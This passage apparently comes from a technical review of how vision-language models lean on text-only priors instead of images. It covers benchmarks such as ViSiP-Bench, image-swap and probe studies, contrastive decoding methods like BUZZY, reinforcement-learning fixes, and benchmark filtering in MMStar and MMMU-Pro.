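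All of these tests assume that models share the same expectations. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing is Believing* that models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, therefore uses each model's answer without the image as that model's prior. It has 4,500 four-option items showing things that are rare but possible. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most leading models answered 114, the correct total.

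Ma and colleagues removed the few items that a model answered correctly without the image. On the rest, they measured how often the model gave the same answer with the image as without it. Every repeated answer is therefore an error, and dividing the rate of repeated answers by the total error rate gives the share of errors that match the prior.

| Model | Accuracy | Kept the blind answer | Share of errors that match the prior |
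|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 26.0 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9 | 30.4 | 89 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63.0 | 30.0 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 42.9 | 51.5 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.9 | 37.0 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.8 | 63.2 | 89 |

*Percentages for six of the 24 models, from Ma and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.*

If errors were unrelated to the prior, about a third would fall on the blind answer. The actual shares are 81 to 90%, for a leading proprietary model as well as small open ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that the text-only prior and the errors are linked on multiple-choice items. It doesn't prove the link for any one item, because the annotators deliberately wrote a tempting expected answer and the other two distractors may have been weak. The test also lacks a matching ordinary picture to show that the model could read the unusual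 one.

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models mostly relied less on the prior, although the paper states that reliance doesn't improve with scale. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the share of kept answers fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. The paper's claim fits some of the six subject areas better than it fits the overall results. Science and mathematics had the highest share of kept answers, and images overrode the prior most easily on questions about physical properties.

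### Swapping in an image that fits another answer

A tester can also replace the original with an ordinary image that makes a distractor correct, leaving the text unchanged. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM items whose answers depended on specific visual features. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings between images and answers.

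The same figures show that GPT-5 used the images on many of the items. The two versions of each item have different correct answers, so the accuracies of a model that ignored the images could add up to no more than 100%. GPT-5's added up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly on at least 35% of the items.

The fall in accuracy may have several causes, including that the new images are harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, or that the model remembered some of the original items. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these. Counting how often the model gave the original answer to the new image would help, because an unclear image should lead to a mixture of errors rather than mostly the original answer.

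Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran a larger test with a control for the effect of changing the image at all. Most of their 2,548 yes-or-no questions ask whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia. For each of these questions that a model answered correctly, they made two swaps:

- Same label: an X-ray from another patient for whom the correct answer is the same
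- Opposite label: an X-ray from another patient for whom the correct answer is reversed

A model that read every image correctly would change none of its answers after a same-label swap and all of them after an opposite-label swap. A model that answered from the question alone would never change its answers. A model that was sensitive only to the image being new would change its answers about equally often after either kind of swap.

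| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

*Percentage of initially correct answers that changed, from Lotfinia and colleagues. They calculated the difference on cases with a usable answer to both swaps.*

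LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question it answered. Mistral's answers sometimes changed, but hardly more often when the correct answer had changed than when it hadn't. The other three VLMs used the X-rays, but they kept about half of the answers they should have reversed.

Misreading an X-ray is enough to produce many unchanged answers, even without any influence from text. The image-only classifier, which consists of a separate classifier for each finding and takes no question as input, still kept 40.5% of its answers after the opposite-label swap, compared with 46.4% for Gemma. The positive differences don't show that a model recognises the finding itself, because the two patients may also differ in other findings, medical devices or the angle of the X-ray, and the model could be responding to those.

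Accuracy would not have revealed these patterns. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% on the full set, above LLaVA-Med at 47.9% and Mistral at 46.6%. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, because it nearly always answered yes.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show why removing an image isn't equivalent to swapping it. When they replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three VLMs that use the image either didn't answer questions about findings or answered "no". These models kept between 25 and 41% of their correct answers, because "no" had been correct for those patients. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3%. These figures depend on a model's default answer and on how many of the correct answers are "no", so they don't measure how much the model relies on the question when it has an X-ray.

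In another test, they blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 9.6% when an equally large patch covered an anatomically matched region elsewhere. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%. The marked region therefore mattered more than the matched one, though only slightly for Qwen.

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence here. The image-only classifier changed only 6.3% of its answers, and one of two radiologists who took a similar test changed 13.3%, so evidence for a finding often remains outside the marked region.

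### Reading the model's internal state

Changing the input shows what an answer depends on but not how the model arrives at it. *Mirage Probes* examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for signs that it is answering without using the image. Its main results come from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The method needs labelled examples, and the labels come from comparing each model's written responses with and without the image:

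1. If both responses give the same answer and use similar words, the response with the image counts as mirage-like.
2. If the response without the image expresses uncertainty or declines to answer, the response with the image counts as non-mirage-like.
3. If the model answers confidently both times but the answer or the wording differs too much, the case is ambiguous and the researchers leave it out.

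They measure similar wording by counting how often each word occurs in the two responses and calculating

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the lists of counts. The threshold is 0.7. "The left lung is clear" and "the right lung is clear" share four of their five words and score 0.8, although they describe different lungs.

A larger problem with the labels is that the rule discards cases in which a model answers confidently without the image and gives a different answer with it, even though the image probably caused the change. The non-mirage examples are instead cases in which the model detected that an image was missing. Much of what the labels capture may therefore be a model's tendency to decline a certain kind of question, rather than whether it used the image when it had one.

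The researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times so that the topic would not reveal the label. If some versions produced a mirage-like response and others a non-mirage-like one, they kept one of each. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. As a check, they trained another classifier on the words of the response alone.

| Model and benchmark | Probe, image run | Words of the response | Probe, difference between runs |
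|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 | 76.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on held-out responses for classifiers trained on the paired questions, from* Mirage Probes*. Guessing would score about 50%.*

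On VQA-RAD, the activations clearly contain information that the word classifier misses. On the other benchmarks, their advantage over the word classifier is sometimes only 1 to 3 points. The high scores in the last column come from probes that also receive activations from the run without the image. Those activations may show that the model was declining to answer, which is how the non-mirage label was defined.

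Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about the label, not that the model uses that information to choose its answer. A test for cause would be to change the activations in the direction the probe found and see whether the model starts or stops relying on the image. The researchers describe their result as correlational and leave such experiments to future work.

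They also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the second, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Cleaner question wording might prevent the first kind but not the second.

The evidence for it is indirect. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question text raised Ovis's probability for the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

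$$\text{PHI} = \log p(\text{key} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{key} \mid \text{bare prompt}).$$

The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, 0.30 for MedXpertQA and −0.41 for VQA-RAD. Since the VQA-RAD questions don't make the correct answer more likely, the researchers suspect that the model invents an image when answering them.

A model can be confidently wrong from text alone, so a low PHI doesn't imply an invented image. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including their question formats. If the probes were less accurate because two mechanisms were mixed together, training them only on questions that need an image should have helped. It didn't, and those probes scored only about 58%. The researchers respond that people and models may need images for different questions. That is possible, but the two-mechanism explanation still hasn't been tested directly.

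### What a result says about one error

If a model answers a question correctly without an added sentence but reliably gets it wrong with the sentence, the sentence caused the error. If rewording an option turns a wrong answer into a right one, the error depended on the wording, though the image may also have been hard to read. An average drop in accuracy across a benchmark doesn't show which individual errors the change caused.

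If a model keeps its answer when the image changes to support another option, it didn't follow the new image. It may have relied on text or misread the picture, and one swap isn't enough to determine which. A probe with 75% accuracy gets one label in four wrong, so its result for a single answer is only weak evidence.

Combining the tests gives a much firmer diagnosis. In the MMSci item, the model chose caption C, about the paternal genome, when the figure showed B, an increase in the maternal genome. Each distractor is the caption of another figure in the same article, so the necessary images already exist. A tester could proceed as follows:

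1. Run the original item with its options in several orders, and continue only if the model usually chooses C's text.
2. Keep the question and options, and show the figures that belong to A, C and D. If the model chooses C for all of them, its choice doesn't depend on which figure it sees.
3. Show the original figure without any captions, and ask in which genome the signal is stronger in the eggs without PGC7. A wrong answer points to a problem with reading the figure.
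4. Return to the original item and replace C with a less attractive caption that is also wrong for this figure.

If the model reads the figure correctly in step 3 and chooses B in step 4, the attraction of C caused the error. If it fails step 3, a weaker distractor might still raise its score, but the model would still be unable to read the figure.

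## Reducing the model's reliance on text

When a distractor's wording leads a model to rely less on the image, researchers can correct the model's scores when it answers, or train it to rely more on the image. Correcting the scores takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged.

### Subtracting the text-only preference

The method that Roh and colleagues propose, BUZZY, runs each item with and without the image. It then lowers each option's score according to how strongly the model favoured it from the text alone:

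$$s(c) = \ell_{\text{mm}}(c) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{txt}}(c).$$

$\ell_{\text{mm}}$ is the logit with the image, $\ell_{\text{txt}}$ is the logit without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The answer is the option with the highest $s(c)$.

Bayes' rule shows why subtraction makes sense. For an ideal reasoner,

$$\log p(c \mid \text{image, text}) = \log p(c \mid \text{text}) + \log p(\text{image} \mid c, \text{text}) + \text{constant}.$$

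Subtracting the whole text term ($\alpha = 1$) would leave only the support that the image gives each option. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, which picks the letter with the highest logit. BUZZY uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Real models don't combine text and image as neatly as the formula does, so only experiments can show which value works best.

In the MMSci item about DNA marks in embryos, the log-odds of the key B over the distractor C are

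$$\ln\frac{0.24}{0.72} = -1.10 \ \text{ with the image}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.04}{0.91} = -3.12 \ \text{ without it}.$$

The correction gives $-1.10 - 0.5 \times (-3.12) = +0.46$, so the odds now favor B by about 1.6 to 1. B's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.55, and the model answers correctly. Any $\alpha$ above 0.35 would have changed this answer.

At $\alpha = 0.5$, an option that the text favours stays ahead of a rival only if its odds with the image are greater than the square root of its odds without the image. In the MMSci item, the odds for C were about 23 to 1 from the text, and the square root of 23 is about 4.8. With the image, the odds were only 3 to 1, so C lost.

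If the odds are still 23 to 1 after the model sees the image, C stays ahead. BUZZY therefore helps only when the image has already moved the model a good part of the way towards the correct answer, and not when the model can't read the image at all.

The same arithmetic applies whether or not the prior was right, so it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the text favours the correct answer over the distractor by 20 to 1, and the model partly misreads a blurred picture, which lowers the odds to 4 to 1. Ordinary decoding still gives the right answer, but BUZZY switches to the distractor because 4 is less than the square root of 20.

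### Where the idea comes from

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that a language model may prefer an answer because it is a common phrase. They proposed scoring each answer by dividing its probability given the question by its probability given a neutral prompt. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the question and the answer. When $\alpha = 1$, BUZZY ranks options by the same kind of quantity, but with the image in place of the question.

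Niu and colleagues applied a related idea to visual question answering in the same year. Their system subtracted the direct effect of a separate, question-only branch before choosing an answer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a version for text called context-aware decoding, which compares a language model's predictions with and without a supporting passage. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) lists a 2024 method, M3ID, that already used an image-free run of a VLM. Roh and colleagues' contribution is to test the idea on the option letters of multiple-choice questions.

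### Other inputs to subtract

BUZZY belongs to a family of methods known as contrastive decoding, which differ mainly in the impoverished input they use for comparison. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) keeps the text and adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds an unhelpful instruction, in this case to avoid any specific identification of the objects shown. Both use the score

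$$(1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{original}}(c) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{impoverished}}(c).$$

At the default $\lambda = 1$, the original run has twice the weight of the impoverished one. BUZZY has the same ratio at $\alpha = 0.5$, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the second input.

Adaptive logit correction (ALC) corrects for a model's preference for certain answer letters. It uses prompts with empty options and a random sample of the benchmark's items, without their answer keys, to estimate how much the model favours each letter. It then subtracts this estimate from the logits, with a weight that depends on the model's confidence.

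| Method | Second input | Average accuracy | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | None | 54.5 | 0.22 |
| Prompt to rely on the image | None | 54.0 | – |
| ICD | Same image, unhelpful instruction | 51.6 | 0.42 |
| ALC | Letter preferences estimated in advance | 54.2 | 0.24 |
| VCD | Noisy image, same text | 55.8 | 0.45 |
| BUZZY | No image, same text | 57.8 | 0.30 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over five models and five benchmarks, calculated from the results of Roh and colleagues. The time for ALC leaves out the runs that estimate the letter preferences.*

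A noisy image may be a poor stand-in for the text-only prior because it can still show part of the answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* that even high levels of noise typically leave a picture's meaning recognisable. When the image does show part of the answer, VCD subtracts some of the visual evidence along with the prior. VCD also takes longer than BUZZY because it processes the image tokens twice.

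ALC's result suggests that letter preferences are not the main problem on these benchmarks, though its estimate of those preferences may be inaccurate. A better check would be to subtract the text-only logits of a different item with the same number of options. Any remaining gain would come from letter preferences or some other general effect, because the subtracted logits would not depend on the content of the original item's options.

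### Results on five benchmarks

Roh and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-3.5-vision, Molmo-7B-D and GLM-4.6V-Flash. BUZZY averaged 57.84%, which is 3.38 points above ordinary decoding and 1.99 points above VCD, the next-best method. It had the highest average for every model, although for Molmo it was only 0.13 points above prompting the model to rely on the image.

The significance tests used only items on which two methods disagreed about the right answer, and checked whether one method won more of those items than chance would explain. BUZZY was significantly better than ordinary decoding in 21 of the 25 pairings of model and benchmark, and better than VCD in 10. These counts apply the usual 5% threshold to each test separately, and they fall to 12 and 6 with a strict adjustment for running 25 tests. The advantage over ordinary decoding is therefore solid on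 average, but the advantage over VCD depends on the model and the benchmark.

The gains also vary between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | +0.9 | +4.3 | +1.5 |
| SciFIBench | +2.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| MMSci | +5.6 | +8.3 | +4.4 |
| MMBench | +2.7 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| MMStar | +2.7 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Average | +3.0 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

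*Gain of BUZZY over ordinary decoding in percentage points, calculated from the results of Roh and colleagues.*

The last column shows results for a model outside the main comparison, which the researchers had trained further on about 7,400 chart questions. It was already more accurate than the others, averaging 68.6%. BUZZY still increased its accuracy, but by less than a percentage point on two of the benchmarks.

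They chose $\alpha = 0.5$ to match the default weighting of VCD and ICD, and then tried other values. Accuracy was similar between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.9 it fell to 55.57%, which is still about a point above ordinary decoding but loses most of the gain. Because they fixed $\alpha$ in advance, they didn't inflate the main result by picking the best value. However, VCD and ICD also ran at their default strengths, which may not suit multiple-choice questions.

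### When subtraction is the wrong correction

All three models in the table gained most on MMSci. This fits how its options were chosen, which leaves almost no information in the text about which caption is correct. Removing a text-based preference therefore discards little useful information.

Other benchmarks may overstate the method's benefit even more. MMStar and SciFIBench favoured questions that earlier models had failed (without images, in MMStar's case), which leaves a higher share of items on which the most plausible option is wrong. People's everyday questions aren't selected this way, so the prior will be right more often and subtracting it will do more harm.

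Medical exam questions are likely to be a harder test for BUZZY. Much of the text-only accuracy on *MedQA-MM* may come from sound reasoning about the patient's history, and subtracting half of the text-only logits would discount this reasoning too. Roh and colleagues didn't test BUZZY on such questions.

Their breakdown by subject shows some losses even on the benchmarks they chose. On MMBench's questions about physical properties, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 64.4%, or about 13 of 219 questions. On MMStar's mathematics questions, it fell from 45.6% to 43.6%, or only 5 of 250. General knowledge about materials and objects would often make the prior right, which could explain the larger drop. But MMBench has 20 categories, so accuracy is likely to fall in a few by chance, and on questions about social relations it rose from 62.2% to 74.4%.

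*Lost in Contrast* cites work showing that contrastive methods correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones, so the average gain is only the difference between the two. A fairer test of BUZZY would give separate results for questions where the prior favours the correct answer and questions where it favours a wrong one. It would also set $\alpha$ on a sample of the questions that the model will face in use.

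*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) describes a method that estimates the language prior from the model's early layers and subtracts it only when it differs from the prediction made with the image. But a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is right, so if the model misreads the image, the method could still subtract a correct prior.

BUZZY also needs the scores of all the options in both runs. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because they differ only by a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, but the method can't be used with a service that returns only the written answer. The method as tested applies only to models that answer immediately with a letter. A model that reasons in writing first would produce different reasoning in each run, so the two final letters would depend on different texts.

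### Doubts about contrastive decoding in general

Researchers first used VCD and similar methods to reduce hallucination, but later work has questioned the reported gains. Many of these gains were measured on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements on POPE "highly misleading" and argues that the methods don't address hallucination.

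*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that the shift in scores does not predict whether a question will lead to a hallucination. Free-form answers improved because a side rule discards unlikely words, which makes random sampling behave more like always choosing the most likely word.

This objection doesn't apply to BUZZY's main result, since Roh and colleagues compared it with a method that already picks the highest-scoring letter. But the study's other recommendation, to compare contrastive methods with controls that have no meaningful structure, does apply. Subtracting another item's logits would be one such control.

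A correction can also change how often a model gives each answer without making it more accurate. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) applied VCD with heavy noise to a model that had been compressed to save memory. Increasing the correction's strength from zero to the usual default raised the share of "yes" answers from 42.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy fell from 85.92% to 83.19%. Counting how often the model chooses each option before and after a correction would reveal this shift.

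Whether a model benefits from BUZZY probably depends on the kinds of errors it makes. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that answer questions about sound, the gains from contrastive decoding were small or even negative when few of a model's errors came from ignoring the audio or guessing under uncertainty. If VLMs behave the same way, a model that mostly misreads images will gain little from BUZZY, even if its text-only prior is strong.

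### Telling the model to rely on the image

Prompting is a simpler approach that can be used with any model, but the prompt Roh and colleagues tried gave an average accuracy about half a point lower than the ordinary prompt. It told models to use the image as the primary evidence and not to rely on "textual plausibility or option wording" when it conflicts with the image. Molmo gained 2.7 points and Phi-3.5 gained 1.0, but the other three models lost accuracy, including Qwen3.5-4B, which lost 4.0 points.

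Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on their pictures of rare but possible scenes. Telling the model to focus on the image slightly reduced the share of items on which it kept its blind answer, from 42.7% to 40.6%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the share to 47.7% and lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 43.1%. VCD reduced the share to about 39%, as did PAI, which subtracts text-only logits and increases attention to the image.

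Such prompts may do so little because an instruction can't improve how well the model extracts information from the image, and the model may not be able to identify which of its preferences come from the text. Neither study tested this explanation.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had a much larger effect in Singla and colleagues' experiments. For three of their four rewritten question sets, they supplied related questions about the same image with the correct answers. The most helpful type of example raised average accuracy by 8.0 to 18.5 points. But those answers give the model facts about the image in words, so the gain doesn't show that the model relied less on text. Writing the examples also requires someone who already knows what the image shows.

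### Training with rewards for correct answers

Singla and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on their rewritten questions. They used a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, in this case eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. Here a correct answer earned 0.7 and the right format earned 0.3.
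3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

In the standard version, the weight given to answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the list of rewards in the group. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

The researchers trained a separate set of added weights for each of the four wordings and left the image encoder unchanged.

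| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question-Guided | 22.2 | 39.3 |
| Subquestion-Guided | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Signal | 34.0 | 60.7 |
| Vision-Grounded | 21.5 | 39.3 |
| Questions from new sources | 40.9 | 48.6 to 58.4 |

*Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B in percent, from Singla and colleagues. The first four tests have 100 questions each, and the last has 200. Its final figure is a range over the four trained versions.*

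The gains on new sources matter most because they show that the model learned more than the style of one dataset. The largest, 17.5 points, is too big to plausibly be luck. Better formatting could still be the cause. Singla and colleagues argue that the new questions rule it out because the reward didn't target them, but a model that has learned to state its final answer clearly will do so on any question.

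It is also unclear whether the training reduced reliance on text. The reward depends on the answer and its format, not on how the model used the image, so better reasoning or clearer answers could raise accuracy without weakening the text-only prior. Singla and colleagues didn't run the trained model without images, which would have helped test this. The questions also weren't multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to questions with attractive wrong options.

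### How much of the gain comes from images?

In a stronger check, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the images hidden, then tested it with real images. They used the same reward for every version.

| Shown with each training question | Gain with real test images | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | +23.8 | 100% |
| Text derived from the diagram | +17.1 | 72% |
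| Nothing | +13.7 | 57% |
| A plain grey picture | +12.5 | 52% |

*Gains in percentage points over an untrained accuracy of 17.5%, from Ye and colleagues.*

Training without any diagrams therefore gave more than half of the improvement. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training on grey pictures produced 78% of the full gain. Singla and colleagues used a different model and different questions, so these shares may not apply to their results. But a large rise in accuracy after this kind of training isn't good evidence that the model has learned to use images better.

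Longer training can worsen a model's use of images. Ye and colleagues continued training for 400 steps with the real diagrams and allowed the image encoder to change too. Accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but on a separate test of finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate, it fell from 45.5% to about 41%. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) describes a similar risk in video models, where rewarding only the final answer can teach the model to ignore the video. At an intermediate reward strength, the model first learned to ignore the video and later stopped ignoring it.

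To solve this, Ye and colleagues changed the questions but still rewarded correctness and format. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. In one plot, the lowest point is at $(-1, -1)$. In a paired plot, that point has moved to $(6, -1)$, so the same question has a different answer. Without the image, the untrained model was right only 0.3% of the time, so it could earn almost no reward from text alone.

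Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 training steps, a version trained on grey pictures had gained essentially nothing, so the improvement came from the images. Adding a caption that gave away the answer to each training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, because the model learns much less from the picture when the text is enough to earn the reward.

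The skill also carried over to question types not used in the training. When the question named the point, accuracy on the 20-point plots rose from 62% to 95%. But these tasks are far simpler than choosing between four captions from a biology article. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) applies the same principle to video models and reports that reinforcement learning on questions that require the video can outperform other training methods.

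### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

Another approach keeps the ordinary questions and changes what the training optimises. Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), the method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, compares how likely the model finds its own answer with the full image and with most of the image hidden. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big).$$

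Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer $o$, $q$ is the question, $I$ is the image, and $I_{\text{mask}}$ is the image with about 60% of its patches blacked out at random. The added term grows when masking the image makes the answer less likely. This term rewards dependence on the image, not accuracy, so the ordinary reward still has to ensure that the answer is correct.

This lets the model raise the score in useless ways. With $\gamma = 0.04$, training collapsed and average accuracy fell from 47.9% to 34.4%. A collapsed model tended to write words unrelated to the question. Additional terms that discourage overly random output prevented collapse at lower values of $\gamma$.

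Wang, Guo and colleagues report overall relative improvements of 4.4 to 17.5%. The largest is over a model whose training had collapsed. The table shows the differences in points, including comparisons with more stable baselines.

| Model and training method | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 |
| 3B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | 3.0 |
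| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| 7B, GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 8.2 |
| 7B, DAPO with a penalty on randomness | 62.3 | 63.2 | 0.9 |

*Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL models in percent, from Wang, Guo and colleagues. The reference penalty keeps a model close to its original version. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.*

The 7-billion-parameter model gains less than a point over either of the better baselines, while the smaller model benefits more. The gains are also uneven across tasks. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy was almost 16 points higher on a counting test and 0.5 to 3.3 points higher on the other three tests that depend heavily on images.

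PAPO doesn't seem to damage performance on questions that need no image. The researchers added pictures of random noise to MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, to see whether the trained model would rely on them, and it did as well as the ordinary model or better. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) refines the approach by measuring how much each word of an answer depends on the image, since many words in a chain of reasoning don't depend on it at all.

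### Weakening priors without losing knowledge

Methods that target the prior directly can do much more damage. Ma and colleagues compared three training methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. One penalises answers that the model would also give when shown an empty image. Another, NaPO, trains the model to prefer answers based on the image over those based on the language prior. Their own method, MAPS, is meant to weaken only the model's strongest expectations.

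| Training | Unusual pictures | MMMU-Pro | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 55.9 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Penalty on empty-image answers | 61.9 | 41.9 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| NaPO | 57.3 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| MAPS | 59.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Ma and colleagues. The first column of figures is for their own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench.*

The penalty gives the best result on pictures that contradict common knowledge and the worst on everything else. It lowers scores by 14 points on MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, and by 18 points on RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs. Testing it only on pictures that contradict common knowledge would make it look like a success.

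MAPS first asks the model ten-option questions about common expectations, such as how water flows. It keeps the expectations for which the model gives one option a probability above 0.90. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 true sentences about rare exceptions to each, and the model trains on those sentences. Lowering the threshold to 0.50, which added many weaker expectations to the training, reduced accuracy on MMMU-Pro to 50.9%. This suggests that the method works better when it targets only the strongest priors.

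The method also worked on six other models. Accuracy on the unusual pictures rose by 3.6 to 8.2 points, and no score on the four other benchmarks changed by more than 0.9. But this is a fairly easy test of whether the gains hold on new data. Claude Opus 4.7 also devised the scenes for ViSiP-Bench, and although the researchers kept the training sentences separate from the test items, both concern exceptions to common expectations. The researchers also haven't shown that MAPS helps with distractors like caption C in the MMSci item, whose appeal nobody has yet explained.

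## Repairing the test: filtering items, rewriting distractors and withholding options

Correcting or retraining a model helps only that model. If a benchmark's text gives answers away, its makers can instead repair the benchmark by filtering out items that models answer without the image, rewriting the questions or distractors, or hiding the options until the model has worked out an answer. Filtering has been used the longest, and its side effects are the easiest to calculate.

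### Two filtered benchmarks from 2024

MMStar began as 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, which eight language models answered without the images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports that 57.2% of the questions from ScienceQA and 46.2% of those from AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, were answered correctly by at least six of the models. The filter kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then picked 1,500 of these, checking that each needed its image and covering a range of abilities and difficulty levels.

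A filter like this also removes some good questions because models guess the answers correctly. If eight models guess at random among four options, three or more of them will be right on 32% of questions. The actual filter removed 48%. Lucky guesses probably removed fewer than 32% of questions, because a model that declines to answer can't guess correctly.

As evidence for its filter, the paper reports that 22 language models scored between 7.2 and 26.4% on MMStar, where chance is 24.6%. But eight of those models had been used to filter the questions. At most two of the eight answered any remaining question correctly, so their average could hardly exceed 25%. The other 14 averaged about 20%, which is better evidence that the filter worked, though refusals lowered some of their scores.

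Language models also can't detect questions that a VLM memorised while learning to use images. To measure this leakage, the paper compares a VLM's blind accuracy with that of its underlying language model. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, compared with 25.7% for its language model, Mixtral. However, Mixtral scored 35.1% when its prompt included two solved examples, so about half the gap may come from refusals or badly formatted answers. On MMStar, none of the 16 VLMs scored above 28% without images, so leakage was not yet a large problem there. A later audit by Degtiarev and colleagues still found slightly more ties between full and blind results than chance would produce.

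*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter rule to filter MMMU's university-level questions. Four language models answered each question ten times without the image, and the researchers removed the question if at least three models each got it right more than five times. If the models made a fresh random guess each time, luck would almost never cause a question to be removed. If each model instead repeated its first guess, luck would remove about 5% of four-option questions. This rule therefore discards far fewer good questions than MMStar's, but it keeps those that only one or two models can answer from text.

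The researchers then raised the usual number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them twice. The final set has 1,730 questions. Chance accuracy fell from 24.9% to 12.8%, and GPT-4o's accuracy with images fell from 64.7% to 54.0%.

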